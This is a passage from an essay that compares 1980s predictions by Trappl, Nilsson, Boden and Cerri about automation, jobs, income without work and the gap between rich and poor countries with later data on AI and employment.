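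Trappl also reprints official American projections for 1982 to 1995. The ten occupations with the fastest percentage growth, most of them technical, would add only 1.0 million of 25.6 million new jobs. The ten adding the most jobs, led by caretakers, cashiers and secretaries, would provide 6.2 million and paid on average 30% less than the typical job. Trappl concluded that new technology would very probably not create as many jobs as it destroyed. But total employment grows by a quarter in the same table, which gives much better support to his other point, that most new jobs would be neither technical nor well paid.

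The projection of 127 million working Americans in 1995 was close to the actual figure of about 125 million. The number of secretaries was projected to grow by 30%, but it fell as managers began to type on their own computers.

Trappl also cared about the quality of the remaining jobs. He describes an almost fully automatic light-bulb factory where, every four and a half seconds, a woman picked up a short piece of aluminium wire with tweezers and put it inside a coil. The engineer had not automated her job because a robot that could do it would have had many abilities the factory didn't need. In another example, an American car parts manufacturer introduced computers at two plants. At one plant, workers could only switch off a faulty machine and call a repairman, and the machines stood idle at least half the time. The other plant trained its workers to program and maintain the machines, paid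 them more, and had 3% downtime. The example shows that managers had a choice about how the technology changed the job, though two plants are little evidence.

Trappl expected office workers to lose their jobs before manual workers. A robot might easily put spare tyres into car boots, but trimming the bushes in a park takes good vision and coordination. He was at best half right for the first few decades, because although computers replaced many clerks and typists, American factories also lost about a third of their jobs between 2000 and 2010, partly to automation and partly to imports.

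Language models have made his order look more plausible, because they write and program much better than robots do gardening. Using payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, while older workers in the same occupations had done better. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records and found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Both results could hold if employers stop hiring beginners before they change anything for their other workers. Both studies mostly cover chatbots that helped a person with a task, so they are weak evidence about the effects of newer systems that can do a day's programming on their own.

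### Income without a job

Nilsson asked, "What's so bad about unemployment?" He thought people feared losing both their income and the satisfactions of work. To replace the lost income, he preferred to give people an income that did not depend on a job. He rejected two common alternatives. A country that slowed down its technology, he argued, would fall behind its competitors and have both unemployment and poverty, while inventing unnecessary jobs would condemn people to pointless toil.

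His most detailed example is the National Mutual Fund proposed by James Albus, an American robotics researcher. The fund would borrow newly created money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and invest about $300 billion a year in automated industries, doubling the 1980 level of investment in plant and equipment. Every citizen would receive dividends. Because the new money could push up prices before the new factories produced anything, the government would require people to buy savings bonds, which it would repay with interest after five years. People would have to buy more bonds when inflation threatened.

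By a rough calculation, this would work slowly. There were about 234 million Americans in 1983, so $300 billion is about $1,300 each. At a 10% return, the first year's money would pay each person $130 a year, and the payments would take two decades to reach $2,600 a year. So much extra investment would probably also lower the return. Alaska has run a smaller scheme since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. It is popular, but the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, which is too little to live on.

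Nilsson expected the change to take one or two generations. In the meantime he wanted shorter working weeks, training for jobs such as teaching and health care, and public works paid for by taxes on automation and consumption. Trappl feared that trade unions would oppose an income independent of work. Restrepo ends with similar options: a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

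The satisfactions of work were harder to replace. Boden had written elsewhere that AI could be "the westerner's mango tree". She pictured Tahiti as a place where fruit was so plentiful that people had time for dancing, children and friends, and she thought AI could give Europeans and Americans the same freedom. Men in particular might take caring jobs and spend more time with their families. She did not expect the transition to be easy, and in her chapter she warned that working and shopping from home could make people lonely.

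Anyone could pick the mangoes by the roadside, but AI has owners, so Boden's picture depends on solving the income problem.

Trappl answered her with the work of Marie Jahoda, a social psychologist who held that a job is part of a person's identity and that even meaningful leisure cannot easily replace it. In the early 1930s Jahoda had helped to study Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose only factory had closed. The unemployed had plenty of time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even after the library stopped charging. They were also very poor, so we cannot tell how much of this came from losing work and how much from losing income. Nilsson pointed to retired people and volunteers who live well without a paid job, and asked how many workers would go back to their old job after inheriting a million dollars. But retired people have usually had a working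 life already, and volunteers know that somebody needs their help. Restrepo thinks full automation would take away that knowledge, because in his model hardly anyone would notice if half of us stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

### Poorer countries

Trappl expected the gap between rich and poor countries to widen. He used a chart comparing the cost of industrial robots with wages, based on work by the researcher Pelton. Robots had become cheaper than American workers in 1976 or 1977, and the chart showed them becoming cheaper than workers in developing countries from about 1985. Companies that had moved production abroad for the low wages would then bring it home and use robots.

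The opposite happened over the next decades, as companies moved far more production to countries such as China, Vietnam and Bangladesh. A robot's low cost matters only if it can do the job, and robots were good at welding car bodies but bad at handling cloth. China became rich enough to automate its own factories and now installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Trappl's forecast could still come true for countries that have not yet industrialised, if robots that can sew are developed.

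Vámos thought AI might narrow the gap if poorer countries received a proper share of it, especially for training and for maintaining equipment. Trappl replied that it was "not really clear" why anybody would share it.

Stefano Cerri, of the University of Pisa, hoped that countries with little money could build their own. He counted western Europe among those falling behind the United States and Japan. His case rested on an odd feature of AI at the time, that a program written for one problem was almost useless for the next. He thought this would last. If so, the leaders' existing programs gave them little advantage, and what counted was people trained to think through each new problem. Pisa had taught about 100 students in two 90-hour courses and considered them at least potential AI workers. A laboratory would need two to four years to train each researcher, salaries 30-50% above those of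 other scientists, and about $50,000 per person for special computers and software. (The scan has "150 K", probably another misread dollar sign.)

Modern AI no longer has the feature Cerri relied on. A company trains one large model that can translate, program and answer medical questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. Cerri's $50,000 per researcher is worth about $150,000 today, so $100 million would equip more than 600 of his researchers.

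Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, give his argument some new support. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at $5.6 million. That figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips, but it suggests that clever engineering can replace some of the money. A laboratory in a poorer country can now start from an open-weight model without paying for its training, and can adapt a small model on a single good computer. But a server for the largest models costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and export controls prevent the sale of the chips to some countries.

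Restrepo distinguishes computing power from the recipe for turning it into useful work. An open-weight model gives a poor country the recipe, but the country still has to buy or rent the computing power. In his model, nearly all the income eventually goes to the people who own that computing power.
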